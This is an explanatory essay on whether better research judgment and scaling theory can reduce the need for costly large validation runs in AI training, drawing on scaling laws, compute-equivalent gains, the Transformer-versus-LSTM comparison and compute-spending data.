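# Whether research judgment and theory can replace large validation runs in AI research

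## What large validation runs are for and what could replace them

Companies that build large AI models keep looking for better ways to train them, such as a new network design or a different mixture of training text. Trying every proposal at full size would cost far too much, so researchers try proposals on small models, keep the ones that help, and then use much more computing power to check that the gains hold in large models. A validation run is a training run that serves as this check, at or near the size at which the developer plans to use the idea. Researchers with better judgment or better theory might need fewer of these expensive runs. The size of that reduction matters more now that AI systems do a growing share of the research.

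### From a small run to a frontier run

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to produce a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb for language models is six FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. By that rule, training a model with 4 billion parameters on 80 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10^21 FLOP. The largest runs are thousands of times bigger. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, took 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and that training GPT-4.5 used between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Nobody repeats a run of that size to test one small change.

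Researchers therefore test an idea on progressively larger models. *LinMix* (2026), a paper on how to choose the mixture of sources in a model's training text, reports the compute used at each size. Training a model with 30 million parameters took 0.2 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour), a model with 100 million took 1.7, a model with a billion took 233, and a model with 4 billion took about 1,700. The project trained 7,168 models with up to 100 million parameters, using about 6,600 GPU-hours in all. Its 44 models with a billion parameters or more took about 25,000 GPU-hours, roughly three quarters of all the compute in the paper's reported experiments. A company that only wants to pick one recipe would probably make fewer large comparisons than researchers who have to show that their method beats rivals. Still, the largest models should be expected to use most of the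 compute whenever each step up in size takes ten or a hundred times as much as the one before.

At a company, tests at increasing scale lead up to the frontier run, one of the largest training runs of its time. That run combines many ideas, so it is a poor test of any single one, and each has to be tested in smaller runs first.

### Loss, scaling laws and compute-equivalent gain

The usual yardstick on the ladder is loss, a number for how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Lower is better. Loss is an imperfect stand-in for what users want from a model, but it moves smoothly as models grow, and that makes it possible to fit a formula to it. Such a formula is a scaling law, and a common form is

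L(C) = E + aC^(-b)

Here C is training compute and L(C) is the loss a model reaches with it. E is the loss that remains no matter how much compute is used, because text is partly unpredictable. The constant a sets the size of the gap between L(C) and E at a given compute, and the scaling exponent b sets how fast that gap shrinks as compute rises. If b is 0.1, doubling compute shrinks the gap by about 7%, and multiplying compute by ten shrinks it by about 21%.

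Small percentages of loss are hard to get a feel for, so researchers convert them into compute. Take a model that uses a new idea and compute C, and ask how much compute the old method would need to reach the same loss. The compute-equivalent gain f(C) is the multiple:

L_old(f(C) × C) = L_new(C)

An idea with a gain of f(C) = 2 has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. Epoch AI calls the actual compute multiplied by this gain "effective compute".

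The important thing about f(C) is the C in brackets. Suppose old and new methods share the same floor E, and write a′ and b′ for the new method's constants. Then

f(C) = (a/a′)^(1/b) × C^(b′/b − 1)

If the idea changes only a, the exponents cancel and the gain is the same at every compute scale. With b at 0.1, an idea that cuts a by 6.7% has a gain of 2 at both 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP. A small experiment is enough to measure a scale-invariant gain like this.

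If the idea raises the exponent even slightly, from 0.10 to 0.11, the gain grows with the tenth root of compute. A gain of 1.2 at 10^21 FLOP becomes 3 at 10^25. At 10^19 it is only about 0.76, which means that the old method needs a quarter less compute to do as well. A laboratory that tested the idea only at 10^19 FLOP would reject it and miss a threefold gain at the frontier. This pattern, in which a method is worse than its rival in small models but better in large ones, is called a crossover. Some gains do grow with compute. Epoch AI cites a comparison in which the gain from the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, over an older design, the LSTM, rose from 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP to 26 at 3 × 10^16. It is much less clear how many useful ideas behave this way.

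### Three jobs of a large run

Researchers may first find an idea in a large run, because some methods have no visible effect in small models and so leave no small result to follow up. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) includes interviews with five researchers from leading AI companies. One gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The researcher said it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. That is a guess about what an experiment would show, but it is plausible.

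More often, the idea already looks good in small models and the large run confirms it. The run measures f(C) at the largest scale, and researchers already have values of f from several smaller scales. Of all the things a large run does, this seems the easiest to replace with a formula.

Large validation runs also help developers avoid failures in the final training run. Training can become unstable, with the loss shooting up and never recovering, and a fault in the code can stay hidden until thousands of chips run it together. Developers therefore make what Epoch AI calls "derisking runs" before they commit to the expensive one. The team behind Olmo, a series of openly published models from the Allen Institute for AI, had a 70-billion-parameter run fail in early 2024. Members of the team discussed the stability work that followed in a conversation on Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models.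 Forethought's interviewees thought that small runs already remove most bugs before a large run starts, which leaves the large validation run to catch the faults that come with size.

A validation run is worth doing only if its expected savings exceed its cost. Suppose it costs 5% as much as the final run and would catch a failure that wastes the entire final run. It is then worth doing only if the chance of that failure is above 5%. A researcher who can reduce that chance to 2% by reasoning no longer needs the validation run, even though some risk remains.

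### Three ways in which thinking could save compute

Researchers could use better judgment to choose experiments. A laboratory would then run as many experiments as before but waste fewer of them on ideas that won't work. Forethought's interviewees disagreed about how much room for improvement is left. One suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value, so choosing well would help enormously. Another thought that many people already choose well, and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could get.

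Researchers could also replace large runs by learning more from smaller ones. They can look for the smallest scale at which an effect appears, stop a run once its outcome is clear, or fit a scaling law to several small runs and use it to predict the result at large scale.

Sometimes theory or past experience already gives the answer, and nobody needs to run anything. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a later generation of the same models, shows how much compute can be spent when theory is lacking. It reports that theory is less developed for post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant, and especially for reinforcement learning, so the team had to run multiple experiments to find good settings. For one step they tried four learning rates (the learning rate sets how large each adjustment to the model is), each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. Choosing that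 one number took almost 37,000 GPU-hours, most of which a formula for the learning rate would have saved.

Replacement is a matter of degree. Few people would launch a frontier run based on an argument alone, and nobody tests every idea at full size. The extrapolation factor, x, is how many times smaller than a frontier run an experiment can be while still telling researchers what they need to know. If x is 1, only full-size tests will do, whereas if x is 10,000, a test needs only a ten-thousandth of the compute of a frontier run. Theory and judgment replace large runs to the extent that they increase x or reduce the number of tests researchers need at a given x.

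### How much compute goes to experiments

Most of an AI company's research and development compute usually goes to work other than the final training runs of released models, though the lowest estimate is about half. The first estimate to get much attention was Epoch AI's for OpenAI in 2024, which put spending on this compute at about $5 billion, with about a tenth going to final training runs. The total rests on press reports of documents for investors, which gave $3 billion for training and another $1 billion as one year's share of a research cost that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed two years and so counted $2 billion for research. Guessing three years would have lowered the share for final training runs only to 8%.

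Data from four other developers help show whether that one company's figures for one year were unusual. Two of them, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, went public in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spend on research compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares those totals with estimates of what the companies' final runs cost. Two other papers use records of GPU time. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) covers Olmo 3, whose models have 7 and 32 billion parameters. Morrison and colleagues note that in an earlier count, which focused on pretraining, development took only about half of the compute. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) uses the logs for Moshi, a speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai.

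| Developer | Unit | Share of final training runs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | dollars | 9.6% | Denain and Wu |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | dollars | 22.6% | Denain and Wu |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | dollars | 12.3% | Denain and Wu |
| Allen Institute for AI, Olmo 3 | GPU-hours | 17.8% | Morrison and colleagues |
| Kyutai, Moshi | GPU-hours | under 4% | López-Rauhut and colleagues |

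The agreement is striking for organisations this different in size, though the individual figures are uncertain. MiniMax's higher share depends on its Hailuo video models. Denain and Wu could only estimate the cost of one of them, Hailuo 02, at between $5 million and $51 million, and leaving the whole family out of the final runs lowers the share to about 12%. They also point out that experiments account for a smaller share of FLOP than of spending, because chips sit idle more often during research, between jobs or while someone looks for a bug.

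More importantly, the figures for "everything except the final run" don't show how much compute would be saved by eliminating large validation runs. At the companies, this category includes synthetic training data, basic research and models that were never released, and neither Denain and Wu nor Morrison and colleagues separate large validation runs from other experiments. The closest evidence is from the Moshi logs, in which 13% of the runs used nearly 89% of the compute. Some of those large runs were surely exploratory and others confirmatory, but a laboratory with a similar distribution of compute would save far more by dropping a few large runs than by dropping hundreds of small ones.

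The breakdowns also suggest where existing knowledge already replaces some experiments. Kyutai spent about 6.5 times as much in total on Moshi's language-model backbone, a fairly standard component, as on the backbone's final training. For the main speech model, which was newer, the multiple was about 40. Olmo 3 shows a gap in the same direction. Development took 68.5% of the compute in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text and for which researchers have well-tested scaling laws, and more than 91% in every stage of post-training. Morrison and colleagues attribute that gap to the size of the final pretraining run, which is much larger than the experiments before it. The Moshi comparison is therefore better evidence, though it comes from a single project.

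### Why the question bears on software-only acceleration

Software-only acceleration is AI progress that speeds itself up through better algorithms and data while the stock of chips stays fixed. AI systems do research that produces better AI systems, which then do research faster.

In a software-only loop, research labour grows but experimental compute does not. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists experimental compute among the inputs that could limit the loop, if more capable AI researchers are of little use without more experiments to run. Most of the five people Forethought interviewed expected a similar limit. Asked to imagine a company with 900 times its present research labour, they guessed at a speed-up of between 2 and 20 times, with the time needed to run experiments as the main constraint. Their scenario even let compute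 keep growing at its recent pace, which a software-only scenario rules out.

Different values of the extrapolation factor, x, lead to very different estimates of how many ideas a laboratory can test. Suppose a laboratory spends a tenth of its research compute on one frontier run and, generously, all the rest on testing ideas. If each test takes as much compute as the frontier run (x = 1), the laboratory can run only nine tests per frontier run, and even a million brilliant AI researchers would have to share them. If each test takes a hundredth as much (x = 100), it can run 900 with the same chips, and at x = 10,000 it can run 90,000.

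## How an idea's value can change with scale

How small a test can be depends on how an idea's gain changes between the scale of the test and that of the frontier run. If the gain is constant, researchers can measure it in whatever model takes the least compute to train. If it varies with compute, they need models of several sizes. If it doesn't appear in small models, they need either a large run or some other reason to believe in the idea.

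This section sorts ideas into five cases by how their value changes with scale. Writers on AI progress often use only two groups, scale-independent and scale-dependent. But "scale-dependent" includes both ideas whose benefit is visible in a tiny model and ideas whose benefit is not, and these are nearly opposite situations when deciding whether a large validation run can be replaced.

### Five ways a gain can behave

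A gain can be about the same at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared a modern Transformer with a "retro" version without four changes developers have made since the design appeared in 2017. The changes affect details such as how the network encodes word order and keeps its internal values in a stable range. The modern version's compute-equivalent gain was about 1.33, and the two versions had nearly equal scaling exponents, 0.093 and 0.089. Even this gain may not be constant, because by the formula for f(C), exponents that far apart make the gain nearly double with each millionfold increase in compute. A laboratory that assumed a constant gain would still adopt the changes and would only underestimate how much they help.

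Other gains grow with compute but are already visible in small models. When the same team compared the modern Transformer with the older LSTM design, the Transformer's gain was 7.9 among very weak models and rose to 29 among somewhat better ones. Mixture-of-experts designs probably follow this pattern too. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token, so it can have far more parameters without much more computation per token. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two estimates of the gain over an ordinary "dense" Transformer, 7 at 10^22 FLOP and 20 at 10^20. The estimates disagree about the size of the gain, but in both it grows with compute. *LLM-e Guess* (Foley, Guo and colleagues, 2025) points out that an early mixture-of-experts model built on LSTMs showed similar benefits with about a thousandth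 of the computation per token used in later Transformer experiments.

A gain can also shrink with scale, as seems to happen with data filtering, which means removing low-quality text before training. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering helps when compute is low, but that the benefit falls as compute rises, until it is best not to filter at all. A plausible reason is that a small run needs only a fraction of the available text and can use the best of it, whereas a large run would use up the best text and start repeating it. A laboratory that relies on small models can therefore adopt an idea that is useless or even harmful at large scale. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, describing many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

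In a crossover, the idea harms small models and helps large ones. The Transformer may also be an example of this. Foley and colleagues cite earlier work in which LSTMs were more efficient at small sizes and Transformers improved as models and datasets grew. The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted also suggest a crossover, since they meet at around 10^13 FLOP when extended downwards. This estimate is rough because the team fitted the curves to results from 10^16 FLOP upwards. A modern chip can perform 10^13 FLOP in less than a second, and nobody would choose a training method based on such a small run. The Transformer therefore counts as either a crossover or a visible, growing gain, depending on the size of the smallest test.

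Multi-query attention crosses over in a different sense. A Transformer has many attention heads, which compare each new token with the earlier ones, and each head normally stores its own numbers for every earlier token. Multi-query attention makes all the heads share one set. In the original 2019 tests, this slightly raised a measure of prediction error, from 1.424 to 1.439, and Foley and colleagues found that it changed efficiency by a factor of 0.91, a loss, in their own small model. But it lets a model generate text faster, because the model fetches much less data from memory. In the 2019 tests, the time to produce each token fell from 46 microseconds to 3.8.

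Multi-query attention saves memory, at some loss of quality, by having a model's attention heads share one set of keys and values. Few people needed it at first because small models working on short texts rarely run out of memory, but it became valuable as models and texts grew. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that later variants recovered most of the lost quality while keeping the memory savings. A laboratory that judged every idea by its loss in small models would have rejected multi-query attention. It could have caught the mistake without a large run by calculating the savings, since a model whose 64 heads share one set of keys and values stores only 1/64 as many of them.

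Finally, some gains appear only once a model is large or capable enough. A common example from post-training is training on human ratings. Epoch AI suggests another, reasoning training, in which models learn to work through a problem before they answer. The mechanism is clear for reasoning training. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever it did in the successful attempts, so if it never succeeds, there is nothing to strengthen. In 64 attempts at a problem, a model that solves it once in 10,000 tries on average has a 0.6% chance of succeeding at least once, while a model that solves it once in 20 has a 96% chance.

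The threshold in this last case is a level of ability, and size matters only because larger models tend to be more able. Better pretraining or easier problems could let smaller models reach it. Forethought thinks the gain from reasoning training probably grows strongly with scale, partly because several papers report that small models stop improving much earlier. But nobody has measured f(C) for reasoning training as researchers have for pretraining.

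Only some of these cases require large tests. A gain that grows with scale is smaller in a small model but still present, and testing two or three model sizes is enough to show that it grows. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100s, a chip several generations old, and still found the difference between the Transformer's scaling exponent and the LSTM's. With hindsight, they knew which two designs to compare and could draw on years of published advice about how to train a Transformer. The inventors of the Transformer had neither advantage, but they didn't need a huge run either. The smaller of their two main models took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to train, about one three-millionth of a 10^25 FLOP run, and on a translation task it did as well as rivals that had used over ten times as much compute.

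### The Transformer against the LSTM

The comparison by Gundlach and colleagues is the best published evidence on how often the gains from an idea have grown with scale. They wanted to explain a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. If that estimate is right, it should be possible to identify which inventions produced the improvement.

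The team began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributes. They changed one component at a time in a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much compute each variant needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Most of the components made little difference. A newer activation function (the formula each neuron applies to its input) had an efficiency gain of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding word order had a gain of 1.44. The learning-rate schedule changed efficiency by less than 5%. The largest effects came from normalising the network's internal values at an earlier point in each layer, with a gain of 1.87, and from replacing plain gradient descent with AdamW as the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into parameter adjustments), with a gain of 1.67. All the tested changes together, including the switch from LSTM to Transformer,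 had a gain below 10, far below 22,000.

To test whether gains grow with scale, one study trained Transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 million to 20.5 million, choosing learning rates separately for each design. It then subtracted an assumed floor of 1.9 from the losses and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute. The scaling exponent was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. With these exponents, the Transformer's gain over the LSTM, f(C), grows in proportion to C^0.39, where C is compute, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4. A gain of 7.9 or 29 times in tiny models could therefore become hundreds or thousands of times in full-size models.

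The curves, extended to the compute that notable models used in 2023 and combined with a few estimates from other papers, give a total gain of 3,360 times over the LSTM. The switch to the Transformer contributes a factor of 352. A later correction to how developers split compute between model size and data contributes another factor of 3.7, which also depends on scale. The remaining factor of about 2.6 comes mostly from mixture-of-experts designs, to which the team assigned a constant gain of 2 based on other people's experiments.

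Because the gains multiply, it makes sense to compare their shares using logarithms. The two scale-dependent changes account for log(352 × 3.7) / log(3,360), or 88%, of the total. If Forethought is right that the gain from mixture-of-experts also grows with scale, the scale-dependent share is higher.

The total of 3,360 is uncertain because it depends on extending the curves by several orders of magnitude. The largest models in the experiment were only about the size of the smallest in *LinMix*, which had 30 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues tested the total's sensitivity by making the gap between the two exponents 25% narrower or wider while keeping the predicted loss at 10^16 FLOP the same, and the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes supplied most of the gain in every version of this test, so the finding about their share is much more reliable than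 the total.

A harder problem is that the comparison may be unfair to the LSTM, because researchers spent years learning how to scale up Transformers and have published very little on scaling up LSTMs. The team tested some alternatives and found, for example, that two layers did worse than one, but they accept that better settings could narrow the gap or even change the exponents. A difference in exponents is still plausible, because an earlier study of speech models, which they cite, also found that Transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs.

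The experiments also kept the training data fixed, and a rival view holds that better data explains most of the progress. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that few changes to the models themselves have had a massive effect, and that improvements in data have had a much larger effect than most of them. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. *pretraining progress is mostly data*, a post on Dwarkesh Patel's website, compares model recipes from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 with datasets of the same period and finds a bigger role for the data, though it calls it naive to conclude that work on models mattered much less. Measurements of loss may not settle the dispute. Both the Gundlach paper and the 22,000 estimate rely on loss on a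 standard body of text, and a commenter in an online exchange about the paper, *I don’t think it helps support the idea that it’s data and not algorithms*, noted that better data probably improves performance on useful tasks more than it improves this loss. Epoch AI thinks that both explanations are partly right, and that better data more easily explains why models kept improving in a year when training compute grew little. Even if data explains most of the progress, laboratories would still have to test at several sizes, because the benefit of a change in data can also depend on scale, as it does with filtering.

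### Why much larger totals are in circulation

Epoch AI's essay on software progress quotes a total gain of over 20,000 from the same research, about six times the 3,360. The larger number comes from the paper's first version, which gave a total of 21,400 up to 2025. The first version's total for 2023 was 6,930, so the two extra years of growth in compute account for a factor of about three. The paper's revision accounts for the other factor of two.

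| | First version (2025) | Revised version (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest LSTM tested | 11.2 million parameters | 20.5 million parameters |
| Transformer's gain at a loss of 5.3 | 6.28 | 7.9 |
| Transformer's gain at a loss of 4.4 | 26 | 29 |
| Total gain over the LSTM, 2023 | 6,930 | 3,360 |
| Share from the two scale-dependent changes | 89% | 88% |

The gains in small models went up slightly between the versions, while the extrapolated total fell by half. Both versions give the same answer on whether the Transformer was worth adopting, but they give quite different estimates of how much it was worth at the frontier, from nearly the same measurements. This is common when a gain grows with scale. A few small models can be enough to show that an idea is good, but far from enough to show how good it will be at full size. Whether a laboratory has to pay for a validation run depends on which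 of these it needs to know, and often it only needs to know that the idea is good.

Epoch AI points out that the first estimate of the difference in exponents extrapolated from LSTM runs below 10^17 FLOP to make claims about 10^23 FLOP.

### Classifying ideas from the literature

Foley and colleagues at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They classed well-known improvements to language models as compute-dependent or compute-independent, and estimated most of the gains from the papers that introduced the improvements. The Transformer had a gain of 10 to 50 and mixture-of-experts 7 to 11, and both were compute-dependent. The compute-independent improvements had smaller gains: 1.7 for rotary encoding (a way of representing word order), about the same for layer normalisation, and 2 to 4 for FlashAttention, which rearranges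 the attention calculation so that the chip spends less time moving data.

They then ran tests on a reduced version of GPT-2. Henry Josephson, a member of the team, puts its size at about 165 million parameters in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025). The supposedly compute-independent ideas did help this small model. Layer normalisation had a gain of 2.2 to 2.4, rotary encoding had a gain of 1.4 to 1.5, and the two combined with FlashAttention had a gain of about 3.5. Multi-query attention, the only compute-dependent idea that the team managed to test properly, slightly hurt performance.

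This fits the classification but supports it only weakly, because a test at one size can't show whether a gain changes with compute. A revised version of the paper used models of 50 million to 110 million parameters, still a narrow range. The team couldn't test mixture-of-experts in such a small model, and they had trouble implementing sparse attention, a method in which each token uses information from only some of the earlier ones. Josephson acknowledges that the classification relied on combining the tests with the literature, without experiments at multiple scales.

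The literature doesn't fill the gap very well. The range of 10 to 50 for the Transformer comes from two comparisons in the 2017 paper, in which the Transformers took 3.3 × 10^18 and 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP to train. These comparisons show that the gain was large at that scale, but they provide hardly any evidence about whether it was growing. The figure of 11 for mixture-of-experts comes from comparing the chip-hours used to train two finished models, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1, which differed in many other ways. If an idea appeared only in the largest models, the team also took that as a sign of compute-dependence. But developers may adopt an idea in large models because those run short of memory, as happened with multi-query attention, and this isn't evidence of how the idea affects loss.

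Josephson calls an advance compute-dependent if its benefits appear only with large amounts of compute and it has little effect or does harm without them. The Transformer, the most important item on the list, doesn't meet that definition, since Gundlach and colleagues found that it gave a gain of 7.9 even in models with a few million parameters. Their results support the weaker claim that the Transformer's benefit grows with scale, which is compatible with finding the next Transformer in small experiments. Whether laboratories could find such ideas without frontier compute is a separate question, and answering it takes more evidence than a list of which gains turned out to be large.

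### When ideas interact

Gundlach and colleagues found that multiplying the gains from individual ideas overestimates their combined gain. Multiplying the separate gains from their ablations, together with the gain from switching to the retro Transformer, predicts that a modern Transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9. For the four changes between the retro and modern Transformers, the prediction was 3.55 and the measurement 1.33. Comparing individual training runs instead of the fitted curves gives 2.7 instead of 1.33, which is still below the prediction.

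Foley and colleagues found the opposite. Their three compute-independent improvements had separate gains that multiply to between 2.4 and 2.8, and the combination achieved 3.0 to 3.1. (These figures are lower than the 3.5 above because the paper's first version adjusted its estimate of compute for how busy the chips were, which makes FlashAttention look costly. Counting training steps alone gives about 3.5, and the combination still does slightly better than the product.)

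The two results may both arise because some ideas work better together, even though the results look contradictory. Suppose two ideas have gains of g₁ and g₂ on their own and s × g₁ × g₂ together, where s is above 1. Foley and colleagues added one idea at a time to an old design, which measures g₁ and g₂, and the product of these is less than the combined gain. Gundlach and colleagues removed one idea at a time from a modern design. Each removal loses the idea's own gain and the benefit of the pairing, so the measured effects are s × g₁ and s × g₂. Their product is s² × g₁ × g₂, which is greater than the combined gain. Gundlach and colleagues offer a similar explanation when they compare an ablation to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably do worse than it did in a Model T. This reconciliation is only a possibility, because the effect that Foley and colleagues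 measured is small enough to be noise.

It makes sense for a laboratory to test ideas in the combination in which it will use them, because their effects can interact. Twenty separate gains of 5% multiply to 2.65, but interactions could easily make the real total half that or a good deal more. A small model is enough to test the whole combination, although interactions are sometimes given as a reason for large validation runs. A large run becomes necessary only if the interactions change with scale. Neither team tested that idea by idea, but the retro and modern Transformers have nearly equal exponents, which suggests that the interactions among those four changes don't change much with scale.

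### Progress compared with what?

A compute-equivalent gain compares a new method with an older one, and if gains depend on scale, the choice of older method can determine whether there appears to be any progress at all. Gundlach and colleagues consider a laboratory that stops doing research but keeps training the same mixture-of-experts Transformer, using more compute each year in line with the historical trend. They assume that mixture-of-experts gives a constant gain of 2 over a dense Transformer. Measured against a dense Transformer, the laboratory's gain therefore stays at 2, so progress is zero. Measured against an LSTM, the gain rises by about 63% a year, according to figures in the paper's first version, because the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. After five years, the LSTM comparison would show an elevenfold improvement in algorithms, even though the laboratory's method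 had not changed.

Both numbers are correct, but they use different references. The LSTM is a reasonable reference for a historian who wants to know what it would cost to build a current model with 2012 methods. For a laboratory deciding whether an idea is worth a validation run, the only useful reference is the recipe it would otherwise use. A gain of 1.2 over that recipe may be very valuable, even though it is much smaller than a gain of 50 over a method that nobody uses any more.

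The choice matters even more for forecasts, because most estimates of the speed of algorithmic progress come from years when compute was growing fast. Forethought uses the first version of the Gundlach paper to separate the two. With compute rising as it did, efficiency rose by a factor of 21,400 from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every 7 months. With compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP, it would have risen by a factor of 155, doubling about every 13 months. The 10^18 level is arbitrary and low, and a higher fixed level would give a larger gain. But even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, a single invention at the start of the period. Without that switch, the doubling time at fixed compute would be far longer.

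## The argument that the largest gains can be found only at frontier compute

The Transformer helped even in tiny models, and it was probably worth far more at the frontier. Some writers draw a stronger conclusion from cases like this: developers need runs near the frontier to discover their best ideas, and not only to profit from them. Josephson holds that the largest advances of the past took a lot of compute to develop and validate, which would make rapid progress from software alone harder than it looks. Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on compute could keep researchers from discovering gains as well as from using them. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

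1. The largest gains depend on scale.
2. Researchers cannot recognise these gains in runs far below frontier compute.
3. With a fixed stock of chips, a laboratory can make only a few runs near the frontier.
4. Better researchers cannot make up for the shortage of such runs.

Together, the four premises imply that a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips can't reach its best ideas, however many brilliant AI researchers it has. The argument fails if any premise is false.

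### Large gains and scale

There is good evidence that the largest gains in pretraining depend on scale. In the comparison with the LSTM, two scale-dependent changes supplied 88% of the total gain, measured in logarithms. Josephson puts the historical share of compute-dependent advances at perhaps 99%, which seems too high given his own team's estimates. If the Transformer gives a gain of 50, mixture-of-experts a gain of 7, and the team's three compute-independent ideas a combined gain of 3.5, the Transformer and mixture-of-experts still supply 82% of the total in logarithms.

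A laboratory may not need the largest gains. Josephson quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as saying that frontier companies often find improvements of about 1.2 times, sometimes 2 times, and occasionally 10 times. Thirteen improvements of 1.2 times would multiply to more than 10 times, provided that each keeps its full effect when combined with the others. A laboratory that missed the rare tenfold improvement would still make progress, but more slowly.

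### The sizes at which ideas first worked

Small tests can be unreliable. One researcher Forethought interviewed said that generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to spot the fakes, may be an example of a technique that fails at small scale and works at large scale. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a paper on evaluating language models, points out that on some benchmarks models score no better than chance until developers train them with a lot of compute. An idea that helps with such a task would show no benefit in a small model.

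One can check how often important ideas were found at frontier compute by comparing the compute their inventors used with the largest runs of the time. Comparing it with today's runs would be misleading, since any experiment from 2017 looks tiny now.

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) reports that the smaller of its two main Transformer models, trained in 12 hours on eight chips, beat every earlier system at translating English into German. On English to French, with eight times as much training data, it did worse than its rivals, scoring 38.1 on a standard measure of translation quality against their 39 to 41. The larger Transformer beat all the earlier single models on both tasks. A team that had tried only the smaller model would have had mixed results, though good ones for the compute used. For French, even the larger model took a sixth of the compute of Google's earlier translation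 system, though for German the two took the same amount. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that all the experiments in the Transformer paper together took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than half of what any rival English-to-French system with a published compute figure had used.

Mixture-of-experts dates from the early 1990s. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) got it to work in large language models in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*. Of their three biggest models, the one that used the least compute trained for 15 hours on 16 chips, or about 6 × 10^17 FLOP at the speed they report. With the same number of passes through the data, it predicted text slightly better than the best earlier model, using 6% of the compute. The one that used the most compute, roughly as much as that earlier model, cut perplexity, a measure of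 prediction error, from 34.7 to 28.0.

One reason Shazeer and colleagues give for the 25-year delay fits the argument: extra parameters matter most with very large datasets, and earlier researchers had worked with at most 600,000 images. Their other reasons are mostly engineering problems that a frontier run would not have solved: chips were bad at switching parts of a network on and off, each expert saw too few examples at a time, and the connections between chips were slow.

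DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, is harder to reconcile with the view that small tests are enough. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning models. By the rule of six FLOP per active parameter per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Barnett catalogued 36 ideas behind V3 and Meta's Llama 3 and, for each idea, added up the compute used in all the experiments in the paper that introduced it. The table compares some of these totals with the compute for V3's training run.

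| Idea used in DeepSeek-V3 | Year | FLOP in the paper's experiments | Share of V3's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 | 1/82,000 |
| Rotary encoding of word order | 2021 | 9.6 × 10^19 | 1/34,000 |
| Training with 8-bit numbers | 2023 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1/30 |
| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design | 2024 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 1/28 |
| Compressed memory for attention | 2024 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 1/21 |
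| Predicting several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 1/9 |
| A new way to keep experts equally busy | 2024 | 2.8 × 10^21 | 1/1,200 |

Most of the recent ideas were developed with a tenth to a thirtieth of V3's compute, which is still a sizable amount. DeepSeek also used its expert design and compressed attention in a complete earlier model, V2, before relying on them in V3. But each total covers every run in a paper, so the largest single test used less compute. Researchers may also have used much more compute than they needed. Barnett makes this point too, and expects that researchers with less compute would run smaller experiments and stop the unpromising ones sooner. He also warns that the totals could understate the compute needed, because papers leave out failed attempts and later checks at scale.

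### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

The best support for the argument comes from reasoning training. OpenAI released a reasoning model first but didn't disclose its size, so the clearest public history is DeepSeek's. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning raised the score of DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students. The same approach brought a 32-billion-parameter model to only 47.0%. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project, reports that a model of that smaller size reached 72.6% after learning to imitate the larger model's answers. A team that had only the smaller model could easily have decided that reinforcement learning wasn't worth pursuing.

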